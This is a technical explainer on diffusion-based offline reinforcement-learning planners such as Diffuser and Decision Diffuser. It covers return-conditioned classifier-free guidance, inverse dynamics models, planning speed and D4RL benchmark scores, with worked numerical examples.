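# Return, constraint and skill guidance in diffusion-based offline reinforcement-learning planners

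## What is a diffusion planner, and how can it be told what to aim for?

A diffusion planner is a machine-learning system that chooses actions by first generating a whole sequence of future states. It generates them with a diffusion model, the same kind of model that turns text into images. The model learns from recordings of past behaviour, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot over thousands of runs, and produces new sequences that resemble them. An agent carries out the first step of a generated sequence, observes where it ended up, and plans again.

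Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced Diffuser in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. To their knowledge, it was the first use of diffusion models for decision-making. Later that year, *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) presented Decision Diffuser, in which a label sets the generator's target, which can be a return to reach, a constraint to satisfy or a skill to show.

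### Learning from a fixed record

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a problem in which one decision leads to the next. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the next state (or the odds of each possible next state) for each state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

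A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that follows one leaves behind a trajectory $\tau$ of states, actions and rewards, and the return of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return, and the agent ordinarily searches by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as learning only from data collected earlier. This is useful where a bad experiment does harm, as with patients or expensive robots.

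Researchers mostly compare offline methods on D4RL, a collection of tasks and recordings that Fu, Kumar and colleagues assembled for this purpose (*D4RL*, 2020). Four of its task families matter here, and *RAD* (2025) and *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) briefly describe three of them.

- In the locomotion tasks one of three simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d) must move as fast as it can without wasting energy, and the recordings come in grades: "medium" from a policy whose training stopped early, "medium-replay" from everything that happened in training up to that point, and "medium-expert" from an even mix of medium and expert runs.
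- In Kitchen a nine-jointed robot arm must complete four household sub-tasks, and the score is the percentage completed.
- In AntMaze a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal, with no reward along the way, and the score is the share of attempts that arrive.
- In Maze2D a point mass, with a state of four numbers (position and velocity) and an action of two (acceleration), must find its way to a fixed goal.

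Maze2D has more than one reward function. Janner and colleagues describe a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, whereas *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) uses a reward based on distance to the goal, which is much easier to learn from.

Returns on these tasks have wildly different sizes, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{\text{average return}-\text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert policy}-\text{return of a random policy}}$$

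The returns in this formula are undiscounted. For Hopper, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −20.27 for the random policy and 3,234.3 for the expert, so an agent that collects 1,607 scores 50. An agent that outperforms the expert scores above 100. For AntMaze and Kitchen, the "expert" figure is an estimate of the highest possible score, according to *Value Memory Graph* (2022).

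*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin* reports that the recorded Hopper runs average 44 on this scale in the medium set and 15 in the medium-replay set. An agent that scored 90 after learning from the medium-replay set would therefore have done far more than imitate the average run.

D4RL is still the default benchmark in 2026, according to *Minari* (2026), but its data was recorded in simulator versions that are no longer maintained. The regenerated datasets in *Minari* are not bit-identical to the originals, and the new maze scores cannot be compared with published Maze2D results.

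### Why not simply learn which actions are good?

Most offline methods do try to. They learn a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from a state and an action. For the second kind, usually called a Q-function, training minimises the squared gap

$$\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

over recorded transitions from state $s$ through action $a$ to state $s'$. The estimate for one step moves towards the reward plus the estimate for the next step. This chaining permits stitching. If one recording runs from A to B and another from B to C, the value of reaching C flows back through B to A, although nobody ever travelled the whole way.

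The problem is that the maximum ranges over all actions, including those never recorded in state $s'$. The network's values for unrecorded actions are guesses, some too low and some too high, and the maximum picks out the high ones. Suppose the recordings at $s'$ contain two actions, worth 5 and 6, which the network values correctly, but it assigns 9 to a third, unrecorded action that is really worth 2. With no immediate reward and $\gamma=0.9$, the target for the preceding step becomes 8.1 when it should be 5.4, and later updates carry the error back to earlier steps.

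An agent with access to the environment would try the third action, receive a reward of 2 and correct its error. Ajay and colleagues note in their appendix that the error is hard to repair offline, because the agent can't try the action. The usual remedy is a penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but this adds settings to tune.

A second tradition learns a model of the environment, then searches for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome (Janner, 2023, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*). It runs into a similar problem, because a strong search procedure finds the places where the model is wrong in the agent's favour. Janner and colleagues (2022) write that the resulting plans "look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". Diffuser was their attempt to remove the separate search. If a model generates only trajectories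 that resemble the recordings, and is steered towards the better ones, then drawing a sample amounts to planning.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The recipe for the generator comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who used it for images. For planning, the "image" is a trajectory in the form of a table of numbers, with one column per time step. Call a recorded table $x_0$. The first half of the recipe destroys it, by adding a little random noise in each of $K$ steps until nothing recognisable remains. There is no need to run through these steps one by one, because a closed formula jumps straight to noise level $k$:

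$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a table of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each step has a number $\alpha_k$ slightly below 1, which sets how much signal that step preserves. The product of these numbers up to step $k$ is $\bar\alpha_k$, which falls from near 1 towards 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps for images. The index $k$ counts levels of noise, not time in the environment, which runs along the columns of the table.

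For example, if one entry of the table is a position of 1.0 and the noise level has $\bar\alpha_k=0.64$, the position is multiplied by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. A noise draw of 0.5 then gives a noisy entry of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

Training then asks a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ to look at the noisy table and the level $k$ and to guess the noise. The loss is the squared error of the guess, averaged over recordings, levels and draws:

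$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{k,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, with a known right answer for every example and no estimates built on other estimates. The loss comes from a bound on the likelihood of the data. Ho and colleagues dropped the bound's weights on the noise levels because the simpler version gave better images.

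Generation runs the process backwards. It begins with a table of pure noise and, from $k=K$ down to 1, removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise back:

$$x_{k-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(x_k-\frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\right)+\sigma_k z$$

where $z$ is another standard normal draw, omitted in the final step, and $\sigma_k$ sets its size. Different starting noise leads to different trajectories.

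Up to a factor, the predicted noise is the direction in which a noisy table becomes less probable: $\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\approx-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\nabla\log p(x_k)$. Subtracting it moves the table towards trajectories that are common in the recordings. Both methods of steering work by changing this direction.

### Diffuser

Each column of Diffuser's table holds a state and the action taken there, and the network denoises all columns together instead of predicting each step from the previous one, as is usual. Janner and colleagues argue that a decision made now depends on where the agent wants to end up, so a plan has no natural order from first step to last. The network is a stack of convolutions along the time axis, and in any one denoising step each column responds only to its neighbours. Repeating this step spreads the agreement between neighbours over the whole plan. In one demonstration,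 they trained Diffuser only on straight-line paths, and it stitched these into V-shaped paths without a value function by joining two lines where they crossed.

A plan is useful only if it starts from the agent's current state. Diffuser ensures this with a method from image repair, where software fills a damaged region to fit the intact pixels. After every denoising step, it overwrites the first state in the table with the agent's actual state, and later steps adjust the remaining columns to fit. The same method can fix the last state to a goal. In Maze2D, Janner and colleagues fixed both the start and the goal, and the model filled in the path.

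To obtain high returns they trained a second network, $\mathcal J$, to predict the cumulative reward of a noisy trajectory. During generation its gradient shifts the mean of each denoising step from $\mu$ to

$$\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla\mathcal J(\mu)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and $s$ a strength that the user sets. The justification treats planning as a question of probability. Let each time step count as "optimal" with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The logarithm of the probability that the whole trajectory is optimal is then the sum of its rewards, plus a constant, and the gradient of that sum is exactly the push in the formula. Since the reward enters only through $\mathcal J$, one trained diffusion model can serve several tasks.

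In the locomotion tasks the agent executes the first action of the plan, observes the new state and generates another plan from scratch. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. It limits the damage from a bad prediction, since the agent acts on the near end of each plan and discards the rest, but it makes every action cost a full run of denoising. Janner and colleagues found a partial cure in warm-starting: add some noise to the previous plan and denoise from there. On one Walker2d dataset a tenth of the usual denoising steps cost little performance. (In Maze2D they skipped the replanning and followed a single plan to the end.)

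Diffuser did no better than random actions when it was used only as a predictor inside a conventional search procedure. More accurate forecasts alone therefore don't explain why Diffuser works.

### Steering with and without a classifier

Diffuser's push comes from Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), where the aim was a picture of a chosen class. They trained a classifier to recognise the class $y$ in noisy images and added its gradient to each denoising step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got a similar effect with no classifier, by running the diffusion model twice, once with the label and once with a blank value $\varnothing$ in its place. Side by side, in the notation of Ajay and colleagues, the noise estimates that go into the denoising step are

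$$\text{classifier guidance:}\qquad \hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)-\omega\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla\log p_\phi(y\mid x_k)$$

$$\text{classifier-free guidance:}\qquad \hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big]$$

The number $\omega$ is the guidance weight. (Ho and Salimans count differently: their $w$ equals $\omega-1$.)

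An appendix to *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) shows that Bayes' rule connects the two lines. The rule gives $\nabla\log p(y\mid x_k)=\nabla\log p(x_k\mid y)-\nabla\log p(x_k)$. Each term on the right is a predicted noise divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$, so substituting them into the first formula produces the second. With perfect networks, both methods would follow the gradient of $p(x_k)\,p(y\mid x_k)^{\omega}$ at each noise level. At $\omega=2$, if one trajectory is ten times as likely as another to have the label, guidance favours it by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

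Suppose the earlier noisy entry of 1.1, with $\bar\alpha_k=0.64$, has $\alpha_k=0.96$, and the network predicts noise of 0.50 when the label is blank and 0.30 when it specifies a high return. At $\omega=1.5$, the guided estimate is 0.50 + 1.5 × (0.30 − 0.50) = 0.20. In the next table, the third column shows the clean value implied by the noise estimate, $(1.1-0.6\,\hat\epsilon)/0.8$, and the last column shows the mean of the entry after one denoising step.

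| Guidance weight | Noise estimate | Implied clean value | Mean after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (label ignored) | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.089 |
| 1 (ordinary conditional sampling) | 0.30 | 1.150 | 1.102 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.225 | 1.109 |

A single step changes little, but the push is repeated at every noise level. With a weight of 1.5, the implied value lies beyond the 1.150 that the model associates with high returns. Any weight above 1 extrapolates like this, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes the sampler as actively moving away from the unguided prediction. The weight also multiplies any error in the difference between the two predictions. If the network has learned to ignore the label, that difference is zero and no weight can restore the label's effect.

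Ho and Salimans measured how guidance strength affects image generation on small ImageNet pictures. Raising the guidance weight $\omega$ from 1.1 to 5 increased the Inception score, which rewards pictures that clearly belong to a class, from 66 to 260. It also increased the Fréchet distance between generated and real pictures from 1.55 to 26, where lower is better. The pictures became more typical of their class and less varied. An agent follows one plan at a time and can probably tolerate less variety, but it cannot follow a physically impossible plan, so image results are only a rough guide to the right weight for planning.

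Conditioning dropout lets one network make both predictions. During training, the program replaces the label with the blank value in a randomly chosen fraction of examples. The network learns what trajectories with a given return look like from the labelled examples, and what trajectories look like in general from the blank ones. Ho and Salimans found that dropout rates of 10 and 20 per cent performed about equally well and that 50 per cent was consistently worse, so unconditional prediction seems to need only a small share of the network's capacity.

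Dropping the classifier is appealing partly because no second network has to be trained on noisy data. Ho and Salimans also worried that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, since the sample may come to fool the classifier without getting any better. In a planner, this would produce trajectories whose returns the predictor overestimates, a familiar problem with value functions. Ajay and colleagues go further and argue that guidance by return requires a Q-function and everything needed to train one. That seems too strong as a description of Diffuser, because Janner and colleagues trained its predictor on the cumulative rewards of the recorded trajectories, but such a predictor can also err on unfamiliar trajectories.

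Classifier-free guidance takes two passes through the large network at each denoising step. It also needs the labels during training, so supporting a new kind of request requires retraining, whereas Diffuser would need only a new $\mathcal J$.

### Policies that take a return as input

A diffusion planner conditioned on return belongs to a family of methods that formed around 2019. Ordinary imitation copies good and bad runs alike. These methods instead label each recorded run with the return it earned and learn to act given that number. Every recording becomes usable, because even a run that earned only 10 is a good example of how to earn 10. At test time the user enters a high number, called the requested return, and hopes the behaviour will match it.

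The best-known member is Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021. It uses the transformer, the network architecture behind large language models, to predict the next action from the requested return and the states, actions and rewards so far. It has no value function, yet Ajay and colleagues describe its results as competitive with offline reinforcement learning. The transformer may not be essential, because Emmons and colleagues reported similar performance the same year from a simple feed-forward network when they chose its size carefully.

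Like Decision Transformer, Decision Diffuser takes the requested return as an input, but it generates future states instead of predicting an action directly. An inverse dynamics model then predicts the action that leads from one state to the next. The guidance weight lets the user strengthen the request's influence beyond what the recordings alone would give it. But the request is still an input like any other. The training loss compares predicted noise with true noise, and no term in it compares the return an agent achieves with the return requested.

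## How does Decision Diffuser turn a requested return into an action?

Decision Diffuser uses two neural networks, a noise model that generates future states and an inverse dynamics model that outputs the action. Only the noise model receives the requested return, so the return affects the action only through the planned next state.

### Training

Ajay and colleagues train both networks on the same recordings. For the noise model, they arrange a stretch of $H$ consecutive states as a table with one column per time step:

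$$x_0(\tau)=(s_t,\,s_{t+1},\,\dots,\,s_{t+H-1})$$

Decision Diffuser's table contains only states, while Diffuser's also contains actions. In the one-legged Hopper task, a state consists of 11 numbers (the height and angle of the body, the joint angles and the velocities), and an action consists of three, the joint torques. With the horizon of $H=100$ that Ajay and colleagues chose for locomotion, a table holds 100 states, or 1,100 numbers.

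Each table has a label $y(\tau)$. When the goal is a high return, the label is the trajectory's return, which Ajay and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. Later papers differ on which rewards this return includes. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes it as the return-to-go, which counts only the rewards from the current step onwards. In *Diffusion Models as Optimizers for Efficient Planning in Offline RL*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) present their use of the return-to-go as a departure from Decision Diffuser. If a run begins badly and then recovers, a label covering the whole run would be mediocre even for the good second half, whereas the return-to-go for that half would be high.

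One loss covers both networks:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb E_{k,\tau,\epsilon,\beta}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(x_k(\tau),\,(1-\beta)\,y(\tau)+\beta\,\varnothing,\,k\big)\big\rVert^2\Big]+\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\big\lVert a-f_\phi(s,s')\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual denoising loss with a label added. The variable $\beta$ implements conditioning dropout. It equals 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and when it is 1, the blank value $\varnothing$ replaces the label. In a batch of 32 tables, about eight therefore train the network to generate without a label. This 25 per cent rate is slightly higher than the 10 to 20 per cent that worked well for Ho and Salimans on images.

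The second term trains the inverse dynamics model $f_\phi$ on single transitions to predict the recorded action $a$ from the recorded state $s$ and the next state $s'$.

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the first term and $\phi$ only in the second, so minimising the sum is the same as training two separate networks. Nothing in the loss therefore pushes the noise model towards transitions that the inverse dynamics model can handle. The noise model learns to plan such transitions only because the recordings consist of them.

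The noise model has the same convolutional architecture as Diffuser. A small network turns the return into a list of 128 numbers, and another does the same for the noise level $k$. The noise model joins the two lists and adds the result to its internal activations in each of its six blocks. When the label is blank, the entries that encode the return are all zero. The inverse dynamics model is a two-layer network with 512 hidden units.

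| Setting | Value in Ajay and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|
| Probability of a blank label | 0.25 |
| Denoising steps $K$ | 100 |
| Horizon $H$ | 100 in locomotion, 56 in Kitchen, 60 in block pushing |
| History | last 20 states |
| Guidance weight $\omega$ | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the task |
| Variance factor | 0.5 |
| Training | 2 million steps with 32 tables each |

### One control step of a Hopper agent

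Ajay and colleagues give the planning procedure in Algorithm 1. For example, a Hopper agent at time step 250 of an episode would choose its next action as follows.

1. The agent observes its state $s_{250}$ and adds it to a queue of the last 20 states, which now runs from $s_{231}$ to $s_{250}$.
2. It fills a table of 11 rows and 100 columns with random numbers of mean 0 and variance 0.5.
3. It overwrites the first 20 columns with the states in the queue, so that the plan continues what has actually happened.
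4. The noise model processes the table twice, once with the label 1 and once with the blank label. The agent combines the two noise estimates into the guided estimate $\hat\epsilon$ by the formula for classifier-free guidance.
5. From $\hat\epsilon$ it computes the mean and variance of a slightly less noisy table, halves the variance and draws the new table.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for each noise level from $k=100$ down to 1, which takes 200 passes through the noise model.
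7. Column 20 of the finished table contains the present state and column 21 the planned next state. The agent passes the two to the inverse dynamics model, which returns three torques.
8. The agent applies the torques, discards the plan and starts again from step 1 at time 251.

To see how the number 1 influences the torques, suppose that the robot is moving forward at 2.0 metres per second. In the recordings, the weaker runs continue from states like this at about the same speed, and the best runs speed up. Near the end of denoising, the noise estimate for the blank label might imply a next speed of 2.00, and the estimate for the label 1 a next speed of 2.08. The implied value is a linear function of the noise estimate, so guidance extrapolates it in the same way. With $\omega=1.4$ the result is

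$$2.00+1.4\times(2.08-2.00)=2.112$$

The inverse dynamics model takes as input a current speed of 2.0, a next speed of about 2.11, and the other ten numbers in each state, but no information about returns. It outputs the torques that accompanied similar changes in the recordings.

Ajay and colleagues always request a return of 1, the top of the scale, and the agent doesn't lower the request after a mistake or towards the end of an episode. The only other control over how strongly the plan favours high returns is the guidance weight. Ajay and colleagues report that the best weight "varies by task" but give no rule for finding it. Comparing weights by the scores they achieve would require trial runs in the environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

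History takes up 20 columns, so the plan extends 80 steps into the future, but the agent uses only the first of them. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed Diffuser with Temporal Condition Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the action depends directly on only the current and next states. The other 79 planned states still influence the action because the noise model denoises all the columns together. A next state that leads to low returns would fit badly with the high-return states planned after it.

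Hu and colleagues write that Decision Diffuser generates its plan from the current state alone, but Algorithm 1 also uses the history of earlier states. A third-party implementation, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.model.template.diffusion*, fixes only the current state, so published results under the name "Decision Diffuser" may come from planners that differ in whether they use the history.

The difference could affect scores. When Hu and colleagues added past states to a planner of their own, its average over nine locomotion datasets rose from 82.9 to 85.3. The gain is a little surprising because the present state in a Markov decision process contains everything about the past that matters for the next transition. One possible explanation is that many of the datasets mix runs from policies of different quality, and the last 20 states can show which kind of run the agent is in when a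 single state often isn't enough to tell.

DI-engine's code fills in two details that Algorithm 1 leaves open or handles differently. During training, it also writes the clean current state into the noisy table, so the network learns from tables like those it receives when planning. It gives the error in that column zero weight because there is no noise there to predict. The code also restores the current state after the last denoising step. Algorithm 1, taken literally, overwrites the history only before each step, so the inverse dynamics model would receive a slightly altered copy of the current state. The code's default guidance weight is 0.1, which leaves only a tenth of the label's ordinary effect, so users should set the weight explicitly.

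### Sampling with less noise

The halved variance in step 5 is a departure from the standard sampler. Let $v_k=1-\bar\alpha_k$ be the variance of the noise in a table at level $k$. The variance of the fresh noise that the standard sampler adds at that level is then

$$\sigma_k^2=(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{v_{k-1}}{v_k}$$

For the noise level in the earlier numerical example ($\bar\alpha_k=0.64$ and $\alpha_k=0.96$), this gives a variance of 0.037 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation to 0.14. Raising the guidance weight from 0 to 1.5 in that example shifted the mean by only 0.02. In any single step, the noise is much larger than the shift from guidance. Guidance still has an effect because its shifts tend to be in the same direction from step to step, while independent draws of noise partly cancel out.

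Ajay and colleagues call this low-temperature sampling and find that it yields state sequences of high likelihood. They compared three variance factors on Hopper medium-expert:

| Variance factor | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 104.3 ± 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 111.8 ± 1.6 |
| 1 (standard sampler) | 107.1 ± 3.5 |

A factor of 0.5 clearly performs better than 0. The same factor scales the random numbers in the initial table, so setting it to 0 removes all randomness from planning, and the same history always leads to the same plan. The advantage of 0.5 over the standard sampler is less certain. If the margins are standard errors, as in the paper's main results, the gap of 4.7 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.8. The spread changed more clearly, more than doubling with full noise. The comparison also covers only one dataset, on which all three versions outperform the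 expert.

The reduced-variance sampler also has a theoretical drawback. The noise model learns from tables with the full amount of noise at each level, but this sampler gives it tables that are somewhat cleaner. The model sees the labels in training as well as in use, and in that sense Ajay and colleagues are right to count it as an advantage of their method that sampling works the same way in both. However, training includes neither the reduced noise nor a guidance weight above 1.

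Implementations also differ here. DI-engine multiplies the noise itself by 0.5, which cuts the variance to a quarter. This variance factor of 0.25 lies between two of the factors in the table, and the ablation includes no score for it.

### Why plan states and not actions?

Ajay and colleagues give two reasons for generating only states, whereas Diffuser generates states and actions together. First, states are usually continuous, while actions are often discrete choices, to which gradual denoising is poorly suited. Second, continuous actions are often joint torques, which change abruptly from one moment to the next. A robot's position and speed still change smoothly, because the body's inertia evens out the forces.

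They tested the second reason in a simulated task in which an arm with three joints must push a red cube to a green circle within 60 time steps. Under position control, an action specifies how far the gripper should move and turn, and a sequence of these actions is smooth. Under torque control, an action sets the torque at each joint, and the sequence is much more jagged. An action has three numbers in both modes, so its size doesn't explain the difference in smoothness.

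For each mode, Ajay and colleagues trained an expert by ordinary reinforcement learning and collected a million transitions, some from the expert's final runs and some from its random behaviour at the start of training. They compared Decision Diffuser with a plain imitation baseline and with CondDiffuser, a variant that also uses classifier-free guidance but generates actions along with the states. The scores are the percentages of attempts in which the cube reached the circle, with standard errors over five training runs.

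| Method | Position control | Torque control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 55.2 ± 1.5 |
| CondDiffuser (states and actions) | 87.3 ± 3.1 | 71.8 ± 3.4 |
| Decision Diffuser (states only) | 87.8 ± 2.8 | 84.7 ± 2.2 |

With smooth actions, it made no difference whether the model generated them. With torques, the variant that generated actions fell 15.5 points, while Decision Diffuser fell 3.1. The resulting gap of 12.9 points is about three times its standard error. The two datasets came from different experts, but imitation lost only 2.1 points with torques, which suggests that the recordings were of similar quality. The result is good evidence for the argument about smoothness, at least on this task. It doesn't test discrete actions, since both modes of control are continuous.

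The advantage also depends on predictable surroundings. It disappeared in an extension of the experiment once Ajay and colleagues replaced enough of the agent's actions with random ones. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) later found in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* that inverse dynamics helped greatly on the D4RL tasks Kitchen and AntMaze but hardly at all on Maze2D, where an action has only two numbers.

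Not all later planners have adopted the design. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) generates only states and adds an inverse dynamics model for robot-arm tasks such as Kitchen. It generates states and actions together for the simulated walking robots Cheetah and Ant, although the argument about torques should apply to robots of this kind.

### When inverse dynamics fails

An inverse dynamics model is reliable only for pairs of states that resemble those in its training data. It outputs an action for any two states, even if no action could lead from the first to the second. If the plan has the robot accelerating faster than its motors allow, the model still outputs three torques, and the robot does not reach the planned state.

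Ajay and colleagues mention this danger for combined constraints and skills, where a plan may contain transitions that no single demonstration showed. A guidance weight above 1 could cause the same problem even when the only request is a high return, because it moves the planned state beyond what the model predicts for that return. In the Hopper example, it moved the next speed from 2.08 to 2.112. An excess this small may be harmless, but it grows with the weight.

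Ajay and colleagues claim that Decision Diffuser avoids the risk of distribution shift, meaning the risk that a learned policy leads to situations that the recordings don't cover. The method does avoid using a value function to evaluate unrecorded actions, but it may still apply the inverse dynamics model to unrecorded transitions, so it may not avoid this risk entirely. The consequences are probably milder, because the method doesn't search for the action with the highest estimated value, a step that can select an action because its value is overestimated. The agent also observes its true state after every action and plans again from there. In one set of experiments, on stacking blocks, Ajay and colleagues replaced the learned model with a conventional feedback controller that followed the planned states.

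A different kind of failure arises when several distinct actions lead from one state to the same next state. The training loss for $f_\phi$ is a squared error, and the guess that minimises it is the average of the recorded actions:

$$f^*(s,s')=\mathbb E\,[\,a\mid s,s'\,]$$

For example, a turntable might be able to rotate by up to 180 degrees in either direction in one time step. If half the recordings turn it by +180 degrees and half by −180, both groups end in the same position, but the average action is 0, which leaves the turntable where it was.

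For a robot like Hopper, such cases are probably rare, because its state includes the joint velocities, and their change over one short step gives a lot of information about the torques. The problem should become more common when the two states are further apart in time. In Lu and colleagues' own planner, the columns can be several time steps apart, so the inverse dynamics model must infer the first action from the present state and a later one. Different sequences of actions could connect the two.

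The remedy is to generate the action too, using a second, much smaller diffusion model conditioned on the two states. This model can produce one of the recorded actions instead of their average. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) uses one with only 10 denoising steps and, like Decision Diffuser's planner, reduces the randomness of its samples. *Ada-Diffuser* does something similar for its state-only plans. Lu and colleagues also used a diffusion model for this step, but it performed about as well as an ordinary regression network. Averaging therefore seems to do little harm to performance on the standard benchmarks. Tasks with clearly different alternative actions, such as the turntable, would be a better test.

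### Planning time

Because the agent discards each plan after one action, it runs all 100 denoising steps every time it acts. On Hopper, Ajay and colleagues measured an average of 1.26 seconds per action. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 time steps takes 21 minutes. This is tolerable in a simulator, which can pause between actions, but not on a physical robot that has to keep its balance.

They reduced planning time with the warm start that Janner and colleagues had proposed for Diffuser, in which the agent adds some noise to its previous plan and then denoises it.

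| Denoising steps | Seconds per action | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no warm start) | 1.26 | – |
| 40 | 0.48 | none |
| 20 | 0.21 | minimal |
| 5 | 0.06 | less than 20 per cent |

Planning time is roughly proportional to the number of denoising steps, so almost all of it is spent running the noise model. Using twenty steps makes planning six times faster with almost no downside. With five steps, the agent can make about 16 decisions a second, but so little noise is added to the old plan that the new one must stay close to it, which is a weakness if something has knocked the robot off course.

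Later planners reduce planning time further by changing how denoising works. Huang and colleagues observed that most denoising steps make a trajectory feasible, and only the last few direct it towards a higher return. Their Trajectory Diffuser therefore replaces the early steps with a transformer, which drafts the future states one after another and is much faster. It then adds some noise to the draft and runs only the last tenth of the denoising steps, using classifier-free guidance as in Decision Diffuser. An inverse dynamics model then supplies the action. Huang and colleagues report that Trajectory Diffuser is 3 to 10 times faster than earlier planners that generate trajectories and scores higher overall.

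Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* that warm starts speed up planning but reduce plan quality. Their Temporal Diffusion Planner spreads the denoising of each state over many time steps in the environment, so the near end of the plan is finished while the far end is still mostly noise. In a plan of 100 steps with 100 noise levels, the first action has no noise left, the second needs one more denoising step, the third needs two, and so on. After the agent executes the first action, the planner adds a column of pure noise at the far end and applies one denoising step to the whole plan, which completes the second action.

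A plan that the agent keeps revising can drift from reality, so this planner compares the actual states with the planned ones and replans from scratch when they differ too much. Even a new plan takes only about half the usual computation, because its distant part stays vague. On D4RL, Guo and colleagues measured 11 to 24.8 times as many decisions per second as with planners that replan from scratch at every time step, with equal or better scores. Like Diffuser, their planner uses a separately trained value predictor for guidance, so the result doesn't show how well the scheme would work with a return as the label.

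A simpler way to save time is to execute more than one action from each plan. *Ada-Diffuser* uses 500 denoising steps, five times as many as Decision Diffuser, but in Kitchen it executes eight actions before planning again, which averages about 63 denoising steps per action. However, the planner cannot react to anything that happens during those eight actions.

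## How well do these planners score, and what produces the scores?

In 2022, Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, about three points above the best method Ajay and colleagues compared it with. Later planners score only slightly higher on locomotion but far higher on the kitchen and maze tasks. Much of that improvement comes from the network, the spacing of the planned states and how the agent picks a plan. Return guidance raises scores a lot on some tasks and lowers them on others.

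### Decision Diffuser's own results

Ajay and colleagues always requested the highest return and averaged the scores over five random seeds. The table compares Decision Diffuser with plain imitation, Diffuser, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and Trajectory Transformer. CQL learns a value function and lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions. Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards one number at a time and searches its predictions for a sequence with a high return. The "partial" Kitchen recordings include some runs that complete all four sub-tasks, while the "mixed" recordings include none.

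| Dataset | Imitation | CQL | Trajectory Transformer | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 55.2 | 91.6 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 90.6 ± 1.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 52.5 | 105.4 | 110.0 | 107.2 | 111.8 ± 1.8 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.5 | 108.8 | 101.9 | 108.4 | 108.8 ± 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.6 | 44.0 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 49.1 ± 1.0 |
| Hopper medium | 52.9 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 58.5 | 79.3 ± 3.6 |
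| Walker2d medium | 75.3 | 72.5 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 82.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 36.6 | 45.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 39.3 ± 4.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 18.1 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 96.8 | 100.0 ± 0.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 26.0 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 |
| **Locomotion average** | 51.9 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| Kitchen mixed | 51.5 | 52.4 | – | – | 65.0 ± 2.8 |
| Kitchen partial | 38.0 | 50.1 | – | – | 57.0 ± 2.5 |
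| **Kitchen average** | 44.8 | 51.2 | – | – | 61.0 |

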